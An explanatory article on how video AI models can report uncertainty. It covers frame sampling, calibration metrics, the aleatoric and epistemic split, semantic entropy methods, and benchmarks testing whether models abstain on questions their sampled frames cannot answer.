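# How video AI models can signal ambiguity, unfamiliar input and bias

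## What a video model sees and what it could report about its own limits

Video AI models are neural networks that take in or produce video. All of them make mistakes, and a wrong answer is usually as fluent as a correct one, so a user who has not watched the video cannot tell them apart. A warning from the model or the software around it would help. What that warning could contain depends on what the model receives, which is much less than a person watching the same recording would see.

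Video AI models come in three kinds. An action classifier takes a short clip and returns a score for each entry on a fixed list of actions, such as "opening a drawer" or "washing dishes". A video-language model takes video frames and a text question, and answers in text. Google's Gemini models and the Qwen-VL models work this way. A video generator produces new frames from a written prompt.

### From footage to answer

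Suppose a camera in a home kitchen records a woman at the counter for twenty seconds. Somebody later gives the clip to a video-language model and asks, "What did she pick up?"

*Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (2025) notes that most such models treat a video as a series of still images. They almost never receive all of these images. At 30 frames per second, the kitchen clip has 600. *HAS* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing frames, states the problem formally: the model can take only K of a video's T frames, where K is far smaller than T, and the quality of its answer depends on which K it gets. The ideal K frames are those that make the right answer most probable, but nobody searches for them exhaustively because that would mean running the model on every possible subset.

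Engineers use simpler rules for this step, called frame sampling. *Meta-Video* (2026), a framework for evaluating video models, distinguishes two. Uniform sampling spreads a fixed number of frames over the whole video, so the gaps widen as the video gets longer. Fixed-rate sampling takes a set number of frames per second, which keeps the gaps constant until the number of frames reaches a cap. By default, Google's Gemini models take one frame per second, which leaves 20 of the 600 kitchen frames, and the developer documentation warns that fast action may lose detail. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that takes two frames per second, up to a maximum of 128 in its main training. If a video is longer than 64 seconds, the 128 frames are spaced further apart to cover it. Videos in the benchmark *VideoOdyssey* (2026) average 109 minutes. At that length, 64 frames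 means one every 102 seconds, and even 256 frames means one every 26 seconds.

Next, the model converts each sampled frame into numbers. Molmo2 uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the patch contains. It then pools each 3-by-3 block of patch vectors into one and projects the result into the format that its language model uses for words. Qwen3-VL merges 2-by-2 blocks and puts a written timestamp (such as "3.0 seconds") before each group of frames, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The resulting units are tokens, which language models also use to represent text. A Gemini frame takes up 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise, so a minute of video at the default rate takes up roughly 4,000 or 15,500 tokens before any sound, which is why video models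 sample so few frames.

The language model then processes the visual tokens, the timestamps and the question as one sequence, and computes a raw score ℓ for every possible next token. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

If "phone", "wallet" and "knife" were the only candidates, with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. This list of probabilities is called the output distribution. The user normally sees only the resulting word, so "phone" looks the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

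An action classifier ends in the same calculation over its fixed list of actions, even when the video shows none of them. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) illustrates the problem with a machine that reads handwritten zip codes. Its ten scores, one for each digit, must sum to one even when the image shows a squashed bug. The machine has no score for "none of the above", and its developers cannot easily add one because they have no data that covers everything else in the world. A video generator also draws its output from a distribution, over whole sequences of frames. But many different videos would satisfy the prompt "a woman picks up a phone", so there is no single right answer to be confident about.

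### Four versions of one clip

The kitchen question can go wrong in at least four ways, and the same clip, slightly altered, serves for all of them.

| Version | What the footage holds | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blur hides the object throughout; it could be a phone or a wallet | Ambiguity |
| B | She picks the object up and pockets it between two sampled frames | Missing evidence |
| C | The camera is thermal, and the model's training data had no thermal video | Unfamiliar input |
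| D | A spatula is in plain view, and the model answers "knife" because kitchens usually go with knives | Bias |

In version A, the uncertainty comes from the input itself (aleatoric uncertainty), and more training would not recover the lost detail. In the thermal footage, the shapes are all there, and a person used to such images could answer. The uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned (epistemic uncertainty), so more training could reduce it. In the spatula clip, the error comes from an association between scenery and objects, not from any flaw in the footage. This error is related to what researchers call static bias, and the output distribution may peak sharply on the wrong word.

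Version B is specific to video: the recording contains the answer, but the model's input does not. How often this happens can partly be calculated. If the sampler takes a frame every Δ seconds, an event that starts at a random moment and lasts d seconds, with d shorter than Δ, has a 1 − d/Δ chance of being missed by every frame. A grab that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 60% chance of being missed at one frame per second and a 20% chance at two. At five frames per second it will always be caught, but a frame or two may still not show what the hand was doing.

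For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions that each depend on a brief event. They timed the decisive events in 300 of the videos and found that 87.7% lasted a second or less. Deleting the frames that showed those events reduced the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 30.7% to 15.7%. Sampling more frames per second helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but was slightly lower at eight and sixteen.

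Models also fail when they have the frames they need. Human reviewers judged that frames sampled at eight per second were enough to answer at least 278 of the 300 questions for each open model they checked, but the models got only 21% to 32% of those questions right. People given a sample of the benchmark's questions scored 84%. Adding frames can also make no difference. On *VideoOdyssey*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 50% with either 64 or 128 frames. Real failures mix the four versions. A model can miss the relevant moment in one clip and misread it in the next, and requesting more footage helps only when it missed the moment.

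### What counts as a signal

A signal is any output that lets a user or another program treat a doubtful answer differently from a sound one. It can be a number ("confidence 0.55"), a refusal, a request for more footage, or a sentence that describes the problem ("the object is too blurred to tell a phone from a wallet"). The sentence is the most informative, if it is true, because a model could report 0.55 for the blurred clip, the gap between frames and the thermal footage alike. The sensible response is to give up in the first case, resample the video in the second, and use another model in the third.

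A commercial product already lets a model request more footage. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, describe a mode in which the model calls a tool to load segments it chooses, at a frame rate it selects, instead of receiving one fixed set of frames. The software logs each request as a separate step. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. This looks like the right remedy for the missed pick-up, since the model could go back and sample that second more densely. But Google presents the mode as a way to save tokens and find moments, and a logged request is weak evidence that the model detected a gap. The model might also stop searching too soon.

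It also matters whether a signal comes from what the model writes, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or a rule outside the model. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) separates these sources more carefully than most papers. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos, with 15 to 18 frames for each video. The model had to return its choice, a confidence between 0 and 1, a yes-or-no flag for abstaining, and the range of frames that supported the answer. These are all self-reports because the model wrote them. In separate calls, Ortiz took the largest of the probabilities that the model assigned to the five answer letters. Outside software computes this number, and the model never states it. A rule outside the model then discarded every answer whose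 confidence fell below a threshold, ignoring the model's abstain flag.

One of Ortiz's examples is a real-life version B. Asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, the model answered correctly from the full set of frames (with its paws) and gave a confidence of 1.00. With six frames, it missed the decisive moments and chose a wrong answer, but still gave a confidence of 0.70. A threshold of 0.71 would have withheld that answer, but 0.54, another threshold Ortiz tabulates, would have let it through.

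A video model is self-aware, in the functional sense, if it has access to information about its own limits and reports that information in its output. The term does not imply consciousness. A separate program that flags thermal footage does not make the model self-aware, though the flag may be just as useful to the camera's owner.

Ortiz traces the idea of machines that decline to answer to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best rule for rejecting a case when both errors and rejections are penalized, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 formalized the trade-off between answering more often and making fewer errors. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel established the largest output probability as the standard baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues showed the same year that modern networks are often overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of the scores corrects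 much of this on familiar data. Whitehead and colleagues applied abstention to questions about still images in 2022, before it was extended to video.

### How to score a signal

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 0.8, eight in ten should be correct. To measure the departure from this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

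ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the share correct and the mean confidence in that bin. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), a study of vision-language models, uses ten bins of equal width. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about home videos. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right (60%). Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first group and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

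AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. For confidence, the positive cases are correct answers. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. These make four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. For a detector of unfamiliar footage, the positive cases are the unfamiliar clips.

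Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers instead of abstaining, and it is meaningful only alongside the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of them wrong has 60% coverage and 10% error. In Ortiz's experiment, accepting every valid answer gave 98.7% coverage and 23.6% error, while the 0.71 threshold reduced coverage to 63.7% and error to 9.4%. Converted to counts, these rates show that the threshold withheld 105 answers, about half of them correct. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) summarizes this tradeoff in a single number, the area under the curve of error against coverage.

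A model can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a model might give ten answers, five correct at 0.98 confidence and five wrong at 0.92. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But all ten fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.95 and only half are right, so the ECE is a very poor 0.45.

Milder cases occur in practice. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state better confidence about still images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, their 4-billion-parameter model's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.735, but its ECE was still 0.335. The reverse happened on CLEVR, a set of questions about simple computer-drawn scenes, where the same model before training had an excellent ECE of 0.025 but an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than chance. It was right 92% of the time, and a model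 with that accuracy can get a low ECE by stating a confidence of 0.92 for every answer, which doesn't help the user tell which answers to doubt.

Whether poor ranking or poor calibration is worse depends on the use. Someone reviewing the ten most doubtful clips of the day needs good ranking and can tolerate inflated confidence. An alarm that acts on its own whenever confidence passes 0.9 needs that confidence to match how often the model is right. Poor calibration is easier to repair, since any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the AUROC unchanged. In the ten-answer example, mapping 0.98 to 1 and 0.92 to 0 would fix the calibration completely. But someone has to learn the mapping from clips with known answers and check it again on new data, because a mapping fitted to daytime colour video may not work once the kitchen camera switches to thermal at night.

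## Ambiguous footage and gaps in the model's knowledge

A model that gives "phone" a probability of 0.51 and "wallet" 0.42 is unsure, but those probabilities don't show whether the uncertainty comes from the footage (aleatoric uncertainty) or from gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the names mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) attribute the growing interest in telling the two apart to practical applications and their safety requirements.

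### Splitting the entropy

A single output distribution cannot separate ambiguous footage from gaps in the model's knowledge, but several models together might. Suppose six networks learn from the same videos and end up with slightly different weights. Researchers call such a group an ensemble and each network a member. On a blurred clip, each member should give "phone" and "wallet" similar probabilities. On thermal footage, which none of them saw in training, nothing has pushed the members towards the same answer, so one may give "phone" a high probability while another gives "wallet" a high probability.

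Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. For an ensemble of M members, engineers average the members' distributions into one, p̄, and split its entropy in two:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It represents epistemic uncertainty and is computed in practice as the total minus the average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalizing this split in 2018 and Smith and Gal with popularizing it the same year.

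| Members' predictions (phone/wallet) | Total entropy | Average of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half say 100/0, half say 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half say 90/10, half say 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the average alone cannot distinguish these cases. The first row shows pure ambiguity and the second pure ignorance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much knowing the model's parameters reduces uncertainty about the label. Knowing which member made the prediction removes all of that uncertainty in the second row and none in the first. If all the members make the same confident mistake, every term is zero and the formula gives no warning. A video generator has no short list of answers to average, so ambiguity and ignorance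 must be separated in a different way.

Engineers obtain members in two main ways. For a deep ensemble, they train the same network several times from different random starting weights, so six members take six training runs. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes this much training as often prohibitive for large language models. The other way requires less training and relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. If they leave it on, every pass through the network uses a different random subset of units and acts as a new member.

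Dropout saves training time but multiplies the time needed for each prediction. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) reports 150 milliseconds for one image on the hardware of the day, and often 50 times as long for 50 dropout passes. At that rate, the 20 sampled frames of the kitchen clip would take 3 seconds in single passes and two and a half minutes with dropout. All 600 frames would take 90 seconds in single passes and 75 minutes with dropout. Newer chips shorten both times without changing the ratio. The extra time shrinks if only the last few layers contain dropout, because the software can run the earlier layers once and reuse the result. Evidential learning, which trains one network to output its own spread of possible predictions, avoids repeated passes.

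### The split arrives in computer vision

Kendall and Gal brought the two kinds of uncertainty together in one vision model, using variances instead of entropies. One of their tasks was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. For each pixel the network outputs a depth ŷ and a noise variance σ², and training minimizes

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the true depth. A large σ² softens the penalty for a wrong depth, but the second term charges for it, so the network learns to raise σ² only where its errors tend to be large. Nobody has to label any pixel as ambiguous. (In the experiments themselves, Kendall and Gal used a variant that penalizes absolute errors.) The learned σ² is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the variance of ŷ over 50 dropout passes.

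They then trained the model on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, which has 400 training images with laser-measured depths. The results matched the theory's predictions. Epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78 as the data grew, while aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. On indoor photographs from another dataset, the model trained on all of Make3D had a higher epistemic variance of 4.87 and an aleatoric variance of 0.46.

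The results for Kendall and Gal's other task, labelling each pixel as road, car and so on, are less clear. When they moved a model from road scenes to indoor photographs, its average aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on images unlike the training data. The epistemic measure rose much more, about ninefold, so the two did behave differently.

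### What counts as irreducible

Even the blurred phone is a hard case for the definition. Kendall and Gal describe aleatoric uncertainty in their paper as noise that would remain even with more data, while on their conference poster they say that greater sensor precision can explain it away. Both descriptions are right, because nothing will sharpen the existing clip, but a better camera would sharpen the next one, and a second camera across the kitchen might have shown the object clearly.

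*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome Y given the input x, so the amount depends on what x includes. The paper uses dice as an example. A fair roll is random, but it becomes predictable if someone measures every relevant physical quantity first.

For video, this matters most when the woman pockets the object between two sampled frames. If x is the 20 frames, no amount of training will reveal what she took, so the uncertainty is aleatoric, but there may be no uncertainty if x is the whole recording. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes the same problem in chatbots. Uncertainty from missing information is irreducible at any fixed point in a conversation, but it becomes reducible once the chatbot can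 ask a question. Uncertainty about what the woman took likewise becomes reducible if the video model can request more frames. The paper also cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's 2009 argument, made for engineering, that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" express which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

Researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in different ways. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 178,000 questions about images, sorted by type of uncertainty. It classifies questions about a missing object as epistemic because more information would settle them. If uncertainty is epistemic only when more training would reduce it, the same questions are aleatoric.

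Whether an error counts as aleatoric can also depend on the network's design. An action classifier that averages its frames and ignores their order could never tell opening a drawer from closing one, however many videos it trained on, but a network that kept the order could. Kirchhof and colleagues describe two schools of thought on such cases. One counts as aleatoric any error that the best model of a given design would still make, while the other counts only errors that no model of any design could remove.

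Researchers have a similar dispute over epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is highest when half the members are certain of "phone" and half are certain of "wallet", because they then disagree as much as they can. But as Kirchhof and colleagues explain, Wimmer and colleagues hold that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as fewer models remain plausible. Only two remain here, so it should be close to zero. In their view, ignorance is greatest when every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, yet mutual information is only 0.28 bits in that case. A third group measures how far an input lies from the training data, so they cannot score this example without knowing how many similar clips the model has seen.

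### Two estimates that rise and fall together

An engineer might still be satisfied if the aleatoric and epistemic estimates responded to different problems. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of their methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, produce the spread of predictions that the entropy formula needs. For each of these, they computed the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve.

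Some correlation between ambiguity and gaps in a model's knowledge is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet's training data and a model therefore has less experience of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas.

Other tests gave similar results, with one qualification about ensembles. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that the two estimates interact during training and that the aleatoric one becomes unreliable on unfamiliar data, but that ensembles separated them best. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also ranks deep ensembles first, provided that every member is trained from scratch. Even then, only the epistemic estimate was unaffected by the other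 kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, which may have made their ensemble members too similar and the correlations worse. Hardly anyone can afford to train several video-language models from scratch, so this approach is of little practical use for them.

Members can also be alike because they learned from the same videos. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that many methods understate epistemic uncertainty because they capture only the variation that comes from the training procedure and miss the variation that a different sample of training data would have produced. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators perform little better than chance once the data contain substantial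 real ambiguity.

Even Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful in training, particularly when engineers must choose which examples to have people label next. It helps them pick clips on which the members disagree and skip hopelessly blurred ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects that two terms cannot cover all the concepts researchers want from them, and proposes starting from the decision at hand. But the entropy formula is less arbitrary than this objection suggests. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the same two terms by breaking up a model's expected loss, using a reversed form of the cross-entropy loss common in training classifiers.

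But the derivation does not show that the estimates track blur and ignorance in a real network, and the ImageNet correlations suggest that they often don't. Kendall and Gal's depth experiment supports the defence better, because the epistemic part shrank as the training data grew. The distinction is useful for asking what would fix an error, but much less reliable when one formula is used to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Two separate methods may work better. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a score for distance from the training data, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15.

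### People as the reference

To test whether a score tracks real ambiguity, researchers need a reference that does not come from a model, and they usually use disagreement among human labellers. If ten people label the blurred clip and split evenly between phone and wallet, the entropy of their labels is 1 bit. If they split nine to one, it is 0.47 bits.

Mucsányi and colleagues compared each method's uncertainty with human disagreement on ImageNet-ReaL, which collects labels from several people for each ImageNet photograph. They measured disagreement as the entropy of each image's labels. Nearly all the methods had a rank correlation with human disagreement between 0.37 and 0.46. A correlation of 1 was impossible because many images had the same level of human disagreement, and the highest possible value is unknown. The results suggest that models pick up some of the ambiguity that people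 see, and that the choice of method matters little, since no method was clearly best.

Human disagreement is an imperfect reference because people may disagree out of carelessness or inexperience. Labellers who had never seen thermal footage, for example, might disagree about a clip that a firefighter would find easy. Labellers who watch the whole recording will also agree on what the woman picked up even if the model's 20 frames skip that moment, so for a fair comparison they have to see the same frames as the model.

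### Entropy over meanings

Everything so far assumes a fixed list of answers. A video-language model can write "a phone", "her phone" or "she picked up a phone", and plain entropy treats these as three different outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model, with some randomness in the choice of words.
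2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A smaller language model checks each pair, and two answers go together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over the groups.

Suppose that ten samples contain "a phone" four times, "her phone" three times and "a wallet" three times. The entropy is 1.57 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer, but 0.88 bits if "a phone" and "her phone" are grouped by meaning, because that leaves only phone (0.7) and wallet (0.3). Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. They also checked the grouping against 300 hand-labelled answers on each of two sets of text questions, and it was right 92.7% and 95.5% of the time.

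Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method into a detector of what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. The score also cannot separate ambiguity from gaps in the model's knowledge, because it uses only one model and so cannot measure disagreement between members of an ensemble. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that for a single model, semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric term of the decomposition, computed over meanings.

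### Adding noise to the picture

Repeated wrong answers are a common problem with images. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that sampling varies only the choice of words, after the network has already turned the image into vectors. If those vectors strongly favor one interpretation, every sample repeats it. In one of their examples, a model mistakes a bag for a pouch and answers "pouch" each time, so its semantic entropy is low.

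To test the explanation, the researchers took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly from VILP, a benchmark in which the wording of a question suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. They converted the model's final image vectors into probabilities over its vocabulary, and used the entropy of those probabilities to measure how definite its reading of each image was. They compared the most definite fifth of the images with the least definite fifth. Every answer in both groups was wrong, but semantic entropy was high only for the least definite group. Adding slight noise to the images raised semantic entropy for the most definite group too. In repeated noise tests with two models and two benchmarks, the average increase ranged from 0.075 to 0.16 and was statistically significant in three of the four combinations.

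Earlier methods sought more varied answers by rewording the question, sometimes while altering the image as well. But a model may answer "What did she pick up?" and "Which object is in her hand?" differently even when the picture is clear, in which case the score measures sensitivity to wording. Huy and colleagues combined every paraphrase of a question with every altered version of its image and grouped the answers by meaning. In the average group from Qwen2.5-VL, 54% of the answers came from a single paraphrase and 39% from a single version of the image, so wording shaped the answers more than the picture did. The gap was small for Gemma 3, at 37% against 35%.

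Their own method, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), leaves the question alone. It makes ten copies of the image with slight random noise in the pixels, samples one answer for each copy, and groups the answers by meaning. It then picks the most typical answer in each group and computes

u = Σ_{k≠k′} w_k w_k′ d(p_k, p_k′)

where w_k is the share of answers in group k, p_k is that group's typical answer, and d is the distance in meaning between two answers. If six copies yield "phone" and four yield "wallet", at a distance of 0.8, then u = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. If all ten agree, u is 0. Despite the name, this is an average distance and not an entropy.

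Huy and colleagues tested five open models (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5) and five benchmarks, though not in every combination. All five models appear on A-OKVQA, four on OK-VQA, and two on each of the others. The measure is AUROC, with wrong answers as the positive cases. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Benchmark | What its questions test | Semantic entropy | Best earlier method | VSE |
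|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Common sense and outside knowledge | 0.702 | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| OK-VQA | Outside knowledge | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| MM-Vet | Mixed reasoning skills | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| VILP | Wording that contradicts the image | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Images that contradict memorized associations | 0.728 | 0.783 | 0.826 |

VSE came first in every comparison, but its lead varied a lot. On A-OKVQA, its lead over the best earlier method ranged from 0.009 for Qwen2.5-VL to 0.073 for LLaVA-NeXT. On VILP, the gain was large for Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.005 for Gemma 3. Most of VSE's improvement over ordinary semantic entropy comes from adding noise to the images. On A-OKVQA, noisy images alone raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma 3, which is within 0.003 of the full method.

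Whether VSE measures visual ambiguity is less certain than its name implies. Huy and colleagues scored it on how well it predicted wrong answers and did not compare it with disagreement among human labellers. The two benchmarks they call visually ambiguous were built to expose misleading habits, so a high score on them may reflect a biased answer that a little noise can change. That is closer to the spatula mistaken for a knife than to the blurred phone. Huy and colleagues also tested adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the questions and answers, or only to the rest of the picture. Noise on the relevant objects was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.791, but noise on the rest worked surprisingly well, at 0.752.

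All of these tests used still images. Anyone extending the method to video would have to decide whether to keep the noise the same from frame to frame, and pixel noise may reveal little about the model's uncertainty over motion, such as whether the woman is picking the object up or putting it down. The method would also take more computation than ordinary semantic entropy, for which the model can encode the frames once and reuse the result for every sample. With ten noisy copies of the kitchen clip, the model would have to encode 200 frames instead of 20.

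## Questions the footage cannot answer

A question is answerable from a set of frames if a careful viewer who saw only those frames could determine the answer. Answerability therefore depends on the input as well as the question. "What did she pick up?" may be answerable from all 600 frames of the kitchen clip but not from the 20 that the model receives. With only those 20 frames, the model should abstain, even if a guess of "phone" would have been right.

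Ambiguity and difficulty are separate problems. Ambiguous frames show the pick-up but fit more than one reading of it. A question is difficult when the frames contain the answer but the model misses it, as happened with most of the Moment-Video questions that reviewers judged answerable. A better model can answer a difficult question, but no model can identify an object that its frames don't show. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related distinction for text models. It examines why a particular model cannot answer a question, whereas earlier benchmarks sort unanswerable questions into types that are the same for every model.

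A question can be unanswerable because the event fell between sampled frames, which denser sampling would fix. If a woman's back hides her hand throughout the clip, only a second camera would help. If the clip ends while she is still holding an object, answering "Did she put it back?" requires later footage. If there is no cat, more footage would not help answer "What breed is the cat on the counter?", so the model should point out the false premise.

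### One question, several right answers

Most long-video benchmarks mark a model's answers against the full recording, so a model that receives only 64 frames scores zero for saying they don't show the relevant moment, but full marks for a lucky guess. For *VirtueBench* (March 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues instead gave each set of frames its own correct answer. They collected 33,400 questions from six existing benchmarks, made the multiple-choice questions open-ended, and discarded any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from one random frame or from general knowledge. They then sampled 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 evenly spaced frames from each video, as far as its length allowed. At least two people reviewed each question and, where the key frames were missing, recorded "The video does not provide enough information" as the correct answer. After further filtering, 1,328 questions remained.

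One question is how many grandsons Gucci's founder, Guccio Gucci, had. The 64-frame version shows only fragments of the family tree, so the model should refuse to answer. The 1,024-frame version shows that his son Aldo had three sons and his son Rodolfo had one, so the right answer becomes four. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly refused at 64 frames but also refused at 1,024.

The published accuracies imply that 510 of the 1,328 questions (38%) are unanswerable at 64 frames. At 1,024 frames, the figure is 87 of the 587 questions whose videos are long enough (15%). Yu and colleagues tested 25 models, all released by 2025, and told them not to guess. These are some of the results at 64 frames:

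| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Keye-VL-8B | 0.2% | 39.7% |

A program that refused every question would score 38% overall at 64 frames, and 14 of the 25 models scored lower. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model recognizes missing evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused the most and did worse on answerable questions than most of the models that almost never refused. Some of those errors may have been needless refusals, which Yu and colleagues did not count separately.

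Precision and recall would distinguish these cases. Precision is the share of refusals that were warranted, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions the model refused. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (May 2026) reports both for spatial questions about occluded scenes. No model exceeded 55% on both. Some refused often and were frequently wrong to do so, while others were more accurate but rarely refused.

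With more frames, fewer questions are unanswerable, but models may be worse at recognizing the ones that remain. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer 58% of the unanswerable questions at 64 frames and 23% at 1,024. The comparison is rough because only the longer videos have a 1,024-frame version. Still, a long input is likely to contain plenty of footage related to the question, which could lead a model to answer anyway.

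Without the instruction not to guess, refusal accuracy fell by nearly half for most models that had refused well, according to Yu and colleagues. Their published comparison covers only the Qwen3-VL models, where the versions that reason before answering lost even more accuracy. Few people asking about a home video would think to add such an instruction, so they would probably get worse results than the table shows.

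### Offering "I cannot determine this"

Multiple-choice tests can make abstaining easier by listing it as an option. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, July 2026) added a sixth option, "I cannot determine this from the video", to 129 questions about the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Each question asks in what order a named character changes outfits during an episode. Three older open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received 16 frames per episode, about one every 73 seconds.

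On the original version of the test, LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered only 23% of the questions correctly, InternVL2 38% and Qwen2.5-VL 37%, and all three rarely chose the "I don't know" option. On the revised version, LLaVA-NeXT-Video never chose that option, InternVL2 chose it for 3.1% of the questions and Qwen2.5-VL for 11.6%.

These percentages represent 0, 4 and 15 questions. If the questions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0% to 3% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 1% to 8% for InternVL2 and 7% to 18% for Qwen2.5-VL. Those intervals are narrow enough to show that all three models rarely abstained on this material. But the questions come from 20 episodes of one show, so the true margins are wider. The result also may not apply to security footage or larger models.

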